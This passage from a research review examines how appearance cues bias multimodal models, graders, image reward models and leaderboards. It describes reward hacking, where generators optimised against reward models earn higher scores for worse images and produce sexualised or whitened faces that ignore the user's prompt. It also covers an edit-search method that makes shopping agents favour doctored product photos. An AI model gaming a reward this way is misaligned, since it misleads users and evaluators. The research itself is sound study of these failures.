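| LLaVA-Mistral 7B | +0.03 | -0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

These are worst cases, like the brightness results. Chance is a less likely explanation here, though, because the researchers set the models to always give the same answer to the same input, and stronger colours tended to produce larger shifts in Qwen2-VL and IDEFICS2. Qwen2-VL's labels became most positive when the good words were green or blue, and most negative when the bad words were red.

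In the long sentences, all the good words came in one half and all the bad words in the other. Qwen2-VL's label always matched the second half, whatever the colours. An incidental cue such as colour can have a large effect in one layout and none in another, because the model may be relying on something else. Here it seems to have relied on which half came last, which is also a poor guide to the meaning.

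The short sentences were designed to be close to ties, with both praise and criticism in each. In a review with ten complaints and one compliment, a green "excellent" might change nothing. It is also doubtful that this is a halo effect. A colour may make a word stand out, or the model may have learned that people often use green for good news and red for bad. Neither explanation involves a favourable impression of the page, and the models made only one judgement about each sentence.

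To look for learned associations in the image encoder CLIP, Ide and colleagues rendered single words in different colours and measured how far each image's vector lay towards "good" or "bad". Green moved the vectors towards "good" and blue towards "bad". This fits the effect of green on Qwen2-VL but not that of blue, so an association between colour and goodness can't be the whole explanation.

They also tested faint text by having the models answer questions about a passage in which one wrong word was black and the rest was grey. IDEFICS2 copied the wrong word into 24% of its answers when the other text was nearly black, and into 36% when that text was nearly white. The model could read very little of the passage even at its clearest, but the increase suggests that poor legibility makes conspicuous words more influential.

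### Marking student work

Handwriting can affect a mark through legibility or neatness, but only neatness could produce a halo effect. If a model mistakes a 7 for a 1, the student loses marks because of a reading error. With a halo effect, the model would read two scripts correctly and still judge the reasoning in the tidier one as better.

Early multimodal graders often misread handwriting. *Evaluating GPT-4 at Grading Handwritten Solutions in Math Exams* (2024) found that GPT-4o had trouble with both students' handwriting and their reasoning. Newer models read handwriting much better. *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (2026) reports about 98% accuracy in recognising handwritten exam answers, including crossed-out and cursive ones. Misreadings would have lowered the grades of three of the 61 students, and all three errors were found when students checked their results. In *Using Large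 Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), models made almost no errors in marking perfect handwritten solutions but had more difficulty deciding how much credit to give partly correct ones.

No study appears to have varied neatness while keeping the answer and its legibility the same. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) examines how accurately and consistently models award marks on each criterion, and how errors differ between subjects. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) reviews the small literature on handwritten work, which mostly compares models' marks with human markers' marks. Close agreement can't rule out a halo effect, because the human markers may favour neat scripts too.

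A direct test would take fairly little effort. Researchers could copy the same set of answers in tidy and untidy handwriting, ask the model to transcribe both versions, and keep only the pairs with identical transcriptions. Any consistent difference in the marks the model gives would then come from how the handwriting looks. Partly correct answers would be the most useful, because a grader has more discretion over them.

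*VLM-SlideEval* (Kang, Bao and Goswami, 2025) comes close to testing for a halo effect. The researchers took 234 slides from public presentations and damaged the layout, wording or style of each by increasing amounts. Damage to the style meant mismatched fonts, odd colours and text that faded into the background. Five models then scored text quality, layout and style in separate prompts, which told them to consider only one criterion at a time. The published results don't compare the text-quality scores of slides with the same words but different styles, which would be needed to find a halo effect. The models agreed with one another much more about layout and style, where the correlation between two models often exceeded 0.8, than about the text, where the highest correlation was only 0.55.

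*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that AI reviewers gave manuscripts slightly higher scores and caught fewer errors when figures were included than when they saw the same text without them. The figures may have impressed the reviewers or taken up some of their attention, and they may also have contained real evidence. As with the résumés in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, comparing a picture with no picture can't show whether its appearance matters. A better test would compare a plain chart with an attractive one of the same data.

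More is known about the effects of wording than of appearance. Jadhav (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, had two models mark 180 student answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing. Some versions had the same content but contained grammatical errors, informal language or non-native phrasing. All three changes significantly affected the essay marks in both models, by between 0.64 and 4.25 standard deviations, although the prompt told the models to ignore style. *Style over Substance?* (2026) found that wording also affects AI reviews of research papers. However, these effects come from language rather than appearance, and essay markers should often give some credit for good writing.

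Marks on one criterion can also affect marks on another without any visual cue. In Sunkavalli's essay experiment, six of the cheaper models first marked five competencies in a single response, then marked each in a separate call. The median correlation between marks, after adjusting for ability, fell from 0.31 to 0.16, so about half of the apparent spill-over seems to come from writing all the marks together. The models received the essays as typed text, so the rest can't come from handwriting or page design.

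### "Beauty bias" in typed answers

The term "beauty bias" was already in use for models that judge only text. Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues used it in 2024, and *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) explains it as a preference for answers with rich Markdown over plain text. Markdown uses typed symbols to mark headings, lists and bold type, such as a pair of asterisks on either side of a bold word. A text-only model receives these symbols rather than the formatted page a person would see, so its preference can't come from visual beauty, though it may have learned that formatted answers tend to be better.

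*Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with identical content, one formatted and one in plain prose, and showed each pair in both orders. Four of the models strongly preferred the formatted version, while GPT-4o was close to neutral. The order made almost no difference, although earlier research had treated it as a major source of bias.

Headings and lists can make an answer easier to read, so the paper also compared the models with people. On a sample of 30 pairs, two annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while the four models chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The sample is small and 57% could easily be chance, but readability as those two people judged it can't explain the gap for the models at the upper end. Researchers could test whether the look of formatting has an additional effect by showing a multimodal model the same two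 answers as finished pages and comparing its choices with those it makes from the text.

### How edited photographs change a model's choices

An online shopping agent may have to choose between products largely from their photographs. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026) developed a method for finding which changes to a photograph make a model more likely to choose it. They applied it to 100 pictures each of products, houses, hotels and job candidates. The product photographs came from Amazon listings in 20 categories.

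An image-editing model first receives a photograph of, say, a backpack on a white background, with a simple instruction to keep the product the same and make the picture more appealing. A multimodal model then sees two versions of the picture, once in each order, and each time picks one and gives a reason. A choice that changes with the order doesn't count. A language model uses such reasons to write a more specific editing instruction, such as putting the backpack on a café chair in evening light. If the new version wins, it replaces the old one and the process repeats.

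The researchers tried three versions of this procedure. The one that performed best in most direct comparisons repeatedly compares two edited pictures. Three votes decide which is better, several new edits compete to replace the loser, and the search stops when the votes are nearly even. The search could run for up to 30 rounds and took 17.4 on average. Gemini 3 Flash cast all the votes during the search. Nine models, including Gemini 3 Flash, then judged the finished pictures.

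Cherep and colleagues interpret the choices as evidence of a "visual utility", a number for each picture that predicts how often a model will choose it. They use the same formula that links scores to choices in a reward model, so if a model picks picture A over picture B 75% of the time, A's utility is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. The utility summarises behaviour and doesn't imply that the model enjoys one picture more or stores such a number.

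Across the four types of picture, the simple edit raised the probability of being chosen by roughly 0.2 to 0.4 compared with the original. The two better search methods often added another 0.1 to 0.3. These probabilities average over comparisons among original, simply edited and fully optimised versions, so the original's probability falls as the other two improve. The final comparisons excluded pairs made from the same starting picture. For products, an edited backpack was compared with a different backpack, so the edit had to outweigh any visible differences between them.

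In a smaller experiment with separate figures for products, the original photographs won 35.9% of their comparisons, simply edited ones won 55.9%, and ones edited using themes learned from the search won 59.2%. The originals' utility was about 0.6 lower on average than that of the edited photographs. If the same formula applies to a choice among ten equally good products, a seller with the only edited photograph would get about 17% of the sales instead of 10%.

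In these experiments, the models saw only pictures and an instruction. A real shopping agent can also read prices, specifications and reviews, and a price difference of a few dollars might matter much more than a utility gap of 0.6. The experiments didn't test that trade-off, so they can't show how much a buyer would overpay for a product with a better photograph.

People also preferred the edited pictures. In an online experiment with 154 participants, the originals won about 30% of their comparisons and the optimised versions won between 62% and 68%, across all four types of picture. That rise of 30 to 40 percentage points is at the low end of the range of effects on models' choices from the simple edit and the better search methods. The models may have picked up ordinary human tastes, which advertisers have long exploited. But a model used by millions of shoppers would repeat the same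 preference in every purchase, much as a shared hiring model does with applicants.

To find out what the successful edits had in common, Cherep and colleagues had a model describe the differences between each original and its final version. They then grouped similar descriptions and had a language model summarise each group. For products, the recurring themes were:

- a lifestyle setting, such as a kitchen, garden or street, in place of a plain background
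- props such as plants, textiles and laptops
- warm or dramatic lighting, sometimes with sparkles or a starry sky
- people or hands using the product
- an open view of the contents, such as a wallet with cash and cards inside.

Images of hotels gained velvet armchairs, plants and well-dressed guests. Images of houses changed to twilight scenes with lusher gardens and no power lines, and images of job candidates gained business suits, offices and smiles.

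The researchers tested the themes by writing them into a photo-editing instruction. Using the same instruction for every kind of product worked less well than simply asking for a more appealing picture. Themes specific to each category did slightly better than the simple request (59.2% versus 55.9%), but the difference was not statistically significant. The themes describe what the search produced, but there is only weak evidence that they explain why models chose one product over another.

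### When a better photograph is fair evidence

A better photograph can give a buyer more information about a product. A hand in the picture shows how large a bag is, and a photograph of an open wallet shows how many cards it holds. If only one seller's picture includes such details, a model has a good reason to prefer that seller's product, as a careful shopper would.

The edits in *Visual Persuasion* don't provide evidence of this kind, because an image model invented the details without access to the actual wallet or bag. A model choosing between the pictures may not have been able to detect this, so its choice might have been reasonable given the images but still mistaken. The remedy in that case is to verify the pictures, because telling the model to ignore them would discard useful information whenever a seller's photographs are genuine.

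Some edits also changed what the buyer would get. Cherep and colleagues required each picture to show the same underlying product, house, hotel or person, but allowed changes to its surroundings and minor amenities. The list of themes includes changing a product's material and adding swimming pools to houses and marble tables to hotels. Hotel guests have reason to prefer a room with better furniture. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that some edits may add real value, and that it is hard to tell how much of the shift in choices this explains. Showing a house at twilight is a clearer case of an incidental cue, since twilight is the same for every house.

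A good photograph may once have also been evidence about the seller. Hiring a photographer costs money, and a seller who expects complaints and returns has less reason to spend it. Anyone can now produce a similar picture with one instruction to an image editor, so a good photograph is much weaker evidence about the seller. A model trained on older listings may have learned a connection between good pictures and good sellers that no longer holds.

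These results don't establish a halo effect, because the models made one overall choice from each pair. They don't show whether the models also judged a backpack on a café chair to be more durable, better value or more likely to arrive on time.

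## Reward models that favour attractive faces and polished images

A reward model trained on people's choices can learn to prefer attractive faces. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, traced this preference from human raters, through reward models, to the pictures that image generators produce.

### Ranking faces for fidelity

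Forty-seven people each ranked 20 sets of four face images. The researchers told them that all the images were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Participants ranked the images either by "image fidelity/quality" or by "aesthetic preference". They then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

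Real photographs contain no generation errors, so a person judging fidelity should have little reason to rank one above another. Mannering and colleagues therefore compared only the two real photographs in each set. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, whether they were told to judge fidelity (p ≈ 0.002) or aesthetics (p ≈ 0.0006). The tendency was significantly stronger under the aesthetic instruction, but these tests don't measure how large it was under either.

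Only the fidelity instruction tests for a halo effect, because attractiveness can fairly count towards an aesthetic preference but is incidental to fidelity. Even with that instruction, the photographs may have differed in more than the faces. None carried CelebA-HQ's "blurry" label, but the researchers didn't match them for lighting or sharpness, and the better-looking celebrities may have had better photographers.

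Another weakness is that the same people ranked the faces and then rated their attractiveness. Liking someone can change how attractive they seem, as it did in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, so a participant who had just ranked a face first for its fine detail might then have rated it as more attractive. The other ratings fit this explanation. Higher-ranked faces also tended to be rated as more trustworthy, though the evidence for this was weaker. They did not tend to get higher ratings for familiarity, which is a more neutral quality. But attractive people may look more trustworthy anyway, so the study can't show which judgement influenced the other. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge the problem, which they could have avoided by having a separate group rate attractiveness.

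### From votes to leaderboard points

Public leaderboards rank image generators by people's votes. On Arena, a well-known example, a visitor types a prompt, sees pictures from two generators and picks one. The site converts the votes into Elo ratings, a system that began in chess. If generator A has rating R_A and generator B has rating R_B, the expected share of votes for A is

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B - R_A)/400))

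The Elo formula is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units, with 174 Elo points equal to one point of reward score. After each vote, points move from the loser to the winner, and more points move if the win was unexpected. The gap between two generators' ratings settles roughly where the expected win rate matches the actual one.

Mannering and colleagues used their participants' rankings to simulate contests between real and generated faces. One simulation matched the less attractive real face in each set against the more attractive generated face, and the other matched the more attractive real face against the less attractive generated one. They ran each simulation 10,000 times with the votes in random order.

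| Pairing | More attractive side | Elo lead, all participants | Elo lead, fidelity instruction | Elo lead, aesthetic instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less attractive real, more attractive generated | Generated, by 33.8 points | Generated, by 124 | Generated, by 117 | Generated, by 131 |
| More attractive real, less attractive generated | Real, by 9.8 points | Real, by 12 | Generated, by 3 | Real, by 24 |

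The attractive generated faces led by 124 points, which gives an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(-124/400)), or 67%. The attractive real faces led by only 12 points, which gives 52%.

The gaps in attractiveness were also very different, so the difference between 124 and 12 does not show a penalty for real photographs. The averages behind the table imply that participants rated the generated faces about 12 points more attractive than the real ones on average, so picking the most attractive real face and the least attractive generated one produced only a small gap. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* also found that people rated generated faces as more attractive.

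A straight line through the two results predicts that the generated faces would lead by about 19 points if both sides were equally attractive. Two results can't show whether a straight line is right, but they give no sign that the real photographs scored higher for being real. Yet Mannering and colleagues interpret the 124 points as attractiveness overriding fidelity, which assumes that the real photographs were better images. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* gives this assumption some support, because people in that study judged real faces to be real more often than faces from a diffusion model, the type of generator used here. But raters might judge quality by more than how real an image looks.

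The standard errors for the simulated ratings, about 0.6 points, reflect only variation between simulation runs, so they shrink as more runs are added. They don't include the much larger uncertainty that comes from having 47 participants.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) lists Arena scores from September 4, 2026. Google's Nano Banana 2 had 1261 points and FLUX.2-dev, an open model, had 1133, so a lead of 124 points is nearly the difference between a leading generator and a middling one. But most leaderboard prompts don't ask for a portrait. Suppose that one vote in ten depends on a face, that one generator wins 67% of those votes, and that the two are otherwise equal. That generator wins 51.7% of all votes, which gives it a lead of about 12 points. This could still reorder close rivals, since only 9 points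 separated Grok's image generator from FLUX.2-Max, with a third model between them. Mannering and colleagues describe their simulation as evidence of a vulnerability, not a measurement of how much any existing leaderboard is distorted.

### Attractiveness in reward scores

Mannering and colleagues next tested five reward models trained on human preferences. They took 100 photographs from CelebA-HQ, a dataset with labels for 40 attributes, such as "young", "wearing hat" and "attractive", and used an image-editing model to strengthen or weaken one attribute at a time. They made four edits of random strength per attribute for each photograph, producing 16,000 images. The reward models then scored these images against the caption "a photo of a face".

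The correlation between the strength of the "attractive" edit and the score was 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3, 0.49 for MPS and 0.30 for ImageReward. No other attribute correlated more strongly with the scores of the first four. For ImageReward, "attractive" came fourth, behind narrow eyes, necklaces and bushy eyebrows. These correlations measure how consistently a score rises with the edit, not by how many points. CLIP, the base for several of these reward models, did not show the same preference, which suggests that the preference comes from training on human choices.

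ImageReward's raters were told to consider fidelity, harmlessness and how well the image matched the text, while PickScore's raters just clicked on the image they preferred. Mannering and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why ImageReward has the weakest link with attractiveness, and their own participants' answers also changed with the wording of the instructions. But the two models also differ in architecture, data and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

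When a language model wrote a specific caption for each image, the correlation with attractiveness usually fell, and for ImageReward it disappeared. The other four models still favoured attractive faces, so vague captions don't fully explain the preference.

An edit that makes a face more attractive may also make the picture sharper or smoother, and editing software may handle some attributes better than others. To avoid this problem, Mannering and colleagues also used unedited photographs. They concentrated on HPSv3, the only one of the five models whose training data included real images. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness in both CelebA-HQ and SCUT-FBP5500, a set of 5,500 faces with beauty ratings. Differences in attractiveness therefore accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores in each dataset. Photographs of different people can also differ in many other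 ways, which the edits had avoided, but the two tests support each other because they have different weaknesses.

Hwang and colleagues found no consistent preference for beauty-filtered faces in the general-purpose graders they tested. Those graders had a different task, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that all image-scoring models have the same bias.

### What the attractiveness labels measure

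These experiments depend on people's opinions of who is attractive, and those opinions are also biased. *Through a fair looking-glass* (2022) reports that in the training portion of CelebA, the larger collection behind CelebA-HQ, annotators labelled 68% of the images of women as attractive but 28% of the images of men. An edit that moves a face towards the "attractive" label may therefore also make it more feminine. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) adds that CelebA's documentation has little information about who assigned the labels or how consistently.

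Two people independently labelled 1,000 of the images for *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), and they disagreed about attractiveness in 377. If each had called a random half of the faces attractive, they would have disagreed on about 500. The label therefore reflects some shared judgement, but also a lot of personal taste.

The beauty ratings in SCUT-FBP5500 are averages over 60 volunteers, which removes some individual quirks. But the volunteers were all aged 18 to 27, according to *Person Perception Biases Exposed* (2020), and *SCUT-FBP5500* (2018) lists only Asian faces (4,000) and Caucasian faces (1,500). MEBeauty might be a better choice. It has only 2,550 faces, but they come from six ethnic groups, and about 300 people from varied backgrounds rated each one, according to *Analysis of Bias in Deep Learning Facial Beauty Regressors* (2025).

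Gender alone can't explain the results for reward models. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 attributes separately, including "male", which was not among the five strongest correlates for any of the five models. Age is harder to rule out, because "young" had the second-strongest correlation with PickScore's scores, at 0.56.

The researchers also predicted HPSv3's scores from all 40 labels at once using LASSO, a form of regression that drops the less useful labels as its penalty increases. "Attractive" stayed in the model until the penalty reached 0.63, while the next label, "wearing hat", dropped out at 0.25, so attractiveness is a good predictor even when gender and age are available. But people may call a face attractive because of its skin, shape, make-up and apparent age together, and LASSO tends to keep a label that summarises many others. The reward model may be responding to those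 features separately.

### Optimising the starting noise

If a reward model favours attractive faces, a generator that uses its scores should produce more of them. Image generators commonly turn random noise into a picture that fits the prompt, and different noise gives a different picture. One way to use the scores is to search for noise that leads to a higher reward, without changing the generator, as *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) does.

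The generator makes a picture, the reward model scores it, and the method calculates which small change to the noise would raise the score fastest. It then makes that change and starts again:

ε_new = ε + η∇[R(G(ε, p), p) + K(ε)]

Here ε is the noise, p is the prompt, G is the generator and R is the reward model. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which the quantity in brackets increases fastest, and η sets the size of each step. K penalises noise very unlike the random noise the generator learned from. The method works with generators that produce a picture in one step, because tracing the effect of the noise through many steps makes the calculation unstable. Fifty rounds take 20 to 50 seconds per picture.

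Mannering and colleagues ran 20 rounds of this procedure on each of 5,000 pictures, with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and HPSv2.1 as the reward model. A separate model, trained on CelebA and SCUT-FBP5500, estimated the attractiveness of the faces on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rose from 0.15 to 0.87 for the generator PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo.

HPSv2.1 had the prompt when it scored the pictures, so it should have scored less attractive faces higher, because they matched the prompt better. But its average score for PixArt-α's pictures rose from 0.284 to 0.348 as the faces moved away from the prompt. PixArt-α could follow the prompt before optimisation, when its faces averaged 0.15, so the reward model made it worse at doing what the user asked.

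The size of the rise is less certain than its direction. The model that measured attractiveness agreed with CelebA's labels only 81% of the time, and it may have learned to associate beauty with youth and femininity, as the annotators did. In a smaller test with 300 pictures, Mannering and colleagues found that optimisation changed 61 faces from male to female and only three from female to male. Most faces whose apparent age changed became younger. No people rated the optimised faces, which would have been the simplest check.

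Eyring and colleagues, who designed the procedure, recommend combining four reward models, partly to prevent reward hacking, in which a generator earns high scores for undesirable images. Mannering and colleagues used only HPSv2.1. Using one reward model is a good way to show what it favours, but a product that combined several might change faces less.

Developers can also use reward scores to train the generator itself, which affects every later picture. Mannering and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 with HPSv2.1 and a face generator with PickScore. In both, average predicted attractiveness rose over three rounds of training, and the faces became younger and more often female. By the researchers' count, ten of the 18 open models on Arena's image leaderboard in August 2026 had been through some form of training on human preferences. Three had not, and the documentation for the other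 five was inconclusive.

### Sexualised women and a drift towards White faces

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used the same noise optimisation to look for other unrequested changes. An automatic classifier flagged sexual or otherwise unsuitable images. With prompts such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone", optimising with PickScore raised the share of flagged images by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The share of the body that was bare skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. In some examples, people lost their clothes and took on sexualised poses during optimisation.

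To study race, the researchers first found starting noise that produced a person of a particular group from a neutral prompt, such as an Asian woman from "a photo of a doctor". They then changed the noise to raise the reward model's score. An ideal reward model would improve the picture without changing the person's apparent race. With HPS, an average of 89.2% of the people who had not looked White at the start did at the end, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. People who looked White at the start overwhelmingly still did at the end. When the researchers changed the noise to lower the score instead, Black, Latino and Asian faces kept their apparent race more often, so the shift towards White faces was not just a side effect of changing the noise.

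CLIP was not trained on human preferences, so its 36.2% can't come from raters' tastes. A preference for attractive, feminine faces can't explain everything either, because ImageReward turned more than 39% of the images of women into images of men. Classification errors may account for part of the change. The researchers determined each person's apparent race by comparing the picture with photographs in CLIP's vector space, and lighter skin might result from brighter lighting or a change of race.

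Abdel Magid and colleagues also had the reward models score sets of images that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest, even when the accompanying text was negative, such as "dishonest". A higher score for "dishonest" is weak evidence of a favourable impression, so the pattern looks more like a general rise in scores for images of White people, whatever the text.

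VQAScore calculates the probability that a multimodal model would answer "yes" when asked whether an image shows what the text describes. Unlike the previous model, it ranked images of White people highest for positive descriptions and much lower for negative ones. We would expect this pattern if apparent race affected a general impression of good or bad, although the cue here is race, not attractiveness. The image sets were imperfect counterfactuals because the images sometimes also differed in details such as earrings, facial hair or background.

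Reward models tended to score pictures of workers higher when the worker's gender was the more common one in that job. The models had evidently learned what people in each job usually look like, as well as which pictures people enjoy.

### Unpolished pictures on request

A user may want a blurred photograph, clashing colours or a frightened face. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested whether reward models give such pictures higher scores when the prompt asks for them. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to ask for qualities that people usually rate as bad, such as poor lighting or unclear detail. A generator made one picture from each original caption and one from each rewritten caption. Each reward model then scored both pictures against the rewritten caption. The second picture should have scored higher whenever it had the requested qualities.

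A large multimodal model judged which picture better fitted the request, and its judgments agreed closely with people's. The table below gives the reward models' accuracy and, for comparison, Mannering and colleagues' correlations for the "attractive" edit.

| Reward model | Correlation with "attractive" edit | Picked the picture that fitted the unusual request |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 76.2% |
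| MPS | 0.49 | 70.6% |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 38.1% |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 85.1% |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 56.5% |

HPSv3 did worse than chance. CLIP, with no training on preferences, was right 91.3% of the time, so even a fairly simple model could handle the requests. PickScore was right 85.1% of the time, about the same as GPT-5, even though it had the second-strongest link with attractive faces. Preferences for attractive faces and for polished pictures therefore seem to be separate biases, and a developer who tests for one can miss the other.

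Guo and colleagues also took pictures of happy people and edited the expressions to show anger, fear or sadness. When the prompt specified the edited emotion, HPSv3 scored the edited picture above the happy original only 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. The figures for the older HPSv2 were 70%, 64% and 88%. The pictures in each pair differ in little except the expression, so these results are stronger evidence than a comparison between unrelated pictures.

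The researchers then compared 2,928 real photographs, taken with deliberate blur, grain or unusual exposure, with clean generated pictures of the same subjects. HPSv3 scored the clean pictures 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 15, even though the prompt described the photographer's chosen style. Style may not explain the whole difference, because the comparison was also between real photographs and generated pictures. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, and about 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, which would rank tenth of 12 on HPSv3's leaderboard of image generators.

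Reward models differ in the kind of polish they favour. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used several of them to train generators that fill in missing parts of an image. Training with HPSv2 produced bright, vivid and highly detailed pictures, while training with PickScore produced dimmer, simpler and more muted ones. HPSv2 training improved a generator whose pictures were plain but made an already vivid generator's pictures look unnatural. The researchers drew these conclusions from looking at sample pictures, so they are less precise than the score comparisons.

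In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a generator with HPSv3 and asked it for a cone-shaped chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. The generator added a person the prompt hadn't mentioned, and HPSv3 still gave the picture a high score. A single example can't show how often this happens, but it illustrates how a bias towards pictures of people can override a simple instruction.

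### The LAION aesthetic predictor

Aesthetic scores can also affect which images a generator is trained on. In 2022, the non-profit LAION released the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which predicts how much people would like an image on a scale from 1 to 10. Its input is CLIP's vector for the image, without a prompt. LAION used it to select about 1.2 billion images with a score of at least 4.5, and Stability AI trained early versions of its generator Stable Diffusion on this collection.

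*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) examined images that scored 6.5 or more, which researchers often treat as high quality. Captions that mentioned women were more common among these images than in the whole collection. Captions that mentioned men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims were less common. Only about one image in 2,000 reached 6.5, and with such a strict cut-off, a small difference in average scores between groups can become a larger difference in how often their images pass.

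The predictor may be responding to the style of the images rather than to women themselves, since images with "woman" in the caption may more often be paintings or professional portraits. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that changed only the person's gender.

The predictor's stylistic preferences are clearer in its scores for art. Taylor and colleagues used it to score 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, and 177 reached 6.5. Sixty of those were Japanese woodblock prints and 72 were oil paintings, with landscapes and portraits especially common. None came from the museum's African, Islamic, Egyptian or ancient Greek and Roman collections. Many objects in those collections are sculptures or vessels, and the predictor seems to favour flat, realistic pictures, so the effects of culture and medium are hard to separate. In a collection made up mostly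 of modern Western art, 208 of the 214 works by Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris street scenes, reached 6.5, compared with one of Picasso's 762.

These tastes came from fairly few people. About 60% of the training images came from an English-language photography competition, with an average of 210 ratings each. Another 34% were AI-generated images rated by 294 enthusiasts, and the 50 most active gave 87% of those ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the remaining 6%. Most images from outside the competition had a rating from only one person. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, said in a video that he weighted the three sources equally because the results suited his taste.

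Unlike the other ratings, the competition ratings reflected how good voters thought a photograph was for a given theme. Photographs on themes such as fear tended to get lower marks, so training on the raw marks could lead the predictor to rate frightening pictures as bad, even if they were good entries for their theme.

This history weakens one of the controls in the study by Mannering and colleagues. They used the LAION predictor as an example of a model not trained on human preferences and found no clear pattern in its response to facial attributes. But the predictor was trained on people's ratings of how much they liked images, which are a form of human preference. Its five strongest correlates were blond hair, a pointed nose, earrings, arched eyebrows and the absence of a moustache, several of which are more common in women. This is closer to the results for captions than "no pattern"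 suggests. The evidence that the preference for attractive faces comes from training on human choices is therefore mainly the comparison with CLIP.

### Whether taste is a fault in a preference model

Developers build preference models to predict what people will like. If two-thirds of people choose the picture with the more attractive face, a model that scores that picture higher is accurate, and removing the difference would make its predictions worse. A company whose users mostly want flattering portraits could reasonably use such a model to set its defaults. Guo and colleagues consider the similar defence that pleasing most users is practical, and agree that majority tastes exist statistically.

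The defence fails when a user has asked for something else. If someone requests an unattractive face, a reward model that scores prettier faces higher has got that person's preference wrong. Developers can build a generator that produces good images by default and still follows such requests. Guo and colleagues found that Google's Nano Banana made conventionally attractive pictures from ordinary prompts but changed them much more than the other generators did when the prompt asked for an unpolished result.

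Reward scores also fail when people use them to answer a different question. Researchers report them as a measure of image quality, and companies cite leaderboard positions as evidence that a generator is better. Mannering and colleagues show four reward models preferring an attractive face from Stable Diffusion v1.5, released in 2022, to an unattractive one from OpenAI's much newer GPT-Image-2, even though the older model's picture had misshapen irises and unnatural teeth. They chose this pair to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen. But a buyer who relied on these scores to learn which generator draws eyes correctly would have got the wrong answer.

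Predicting a taste is also different from optimising for it. Suppose that 60% of people prefer the more attractive of two otherwise equal portraits. A reward model can represent this accurately with a score difference of 0.4 points. If a developer always keeps the higher-scoring picture, every user gets the more attractive face, including the 40% who preferred the other one. Repeating this selection over many rounds of training can remove almost all the variety, even when the majority preference is mild.

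Maximising the score can produce pictures that most people dislike. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes reward hacking as a rise in scores while people judge the images to be worse. Ban and colleagues, some of whom work for Arena, trained a reward model on about 5 million of the site's votes and used it to train image generators. When they optimised for this preference score alone, the score kept rising while picture quality levelled off and then fell. A Gemini model acting as judge preferred the best resulting version of FLUX.2-dev to the original only 50.7% of the time. For the generator Ideogram 4, the figure was 26.6%.

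The judge in those comparisons was another model, which may have its own biases. But human voters later preferred a version of FLUX.2-dev whose training also rewarded following the prompt, placing it 57 Elo points above the original. A further refinement raised the gain to 69. Even with the extra reward, the intermediate version sometimes produced something like a photograph when the prompt requested a storybook illustration.

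The defence also assumes that the model represents most people's taste. Whether it does depends on who supplied the ratings and which ratings the developers kept. According to Guo and colleagues, about 89% of HPSv3's annotators were aged 18 to 40. To qualify, annotators had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time, and the developers trained the model only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. These rules make the data cleaner, but they remove the pictures people disagree about, which are especially likely to include unusual art.

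## Moderating images

Platforms moderate images by checking them against their rules. A human or model moderator may remove an image, limit how many people see it, or rate how serious a violation is. Under a rule against selling drugs, the seller's attractiveness is irrelevant, which makes it an incidental cue. Under a rule against sexual content, clothing and pose may be evidence of a violation, but facial attractiveness is not.

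### Leniency and sexualisation

Looks could affect a moderating model's decisions in two opposite ways. The models in *Beauty and the Bias* attributed better character to better-looking people, and a moderating model that did the same might judge violations in images of them to be less likely or less serious. This leniency would be a halo effect, and a well-lit, expensive-looking scene might also produce it. Sexualisation makes the model stricter, because it treats an attractive body as a sign of sexual content.

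| Outcome for the more attractive picture | Leniency | Sexualisation |
|---|---|---|
| Removal for sexual content | Less likely | More likely |
| Removal for other violations | Less likely | No change |
| Severity rating | Lower | Higher, but only for sexual content |
| Reach | Greater | Smaller if the platform hides suggestive pictures, greater if its feed promotes them |

Under a sexual-content rule, leniency towards attractive people and sexualisation of them can cancel out. If leniency lowers the removal rate for attractive people in swimwear by 4 percentage points and sexualisation raises it by 4, a test will find no difference between them and less attractive people. Pictures of people selling drugs would reveal the leniency, because sexualisation should not affect their removal rate.

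### Raciness scores

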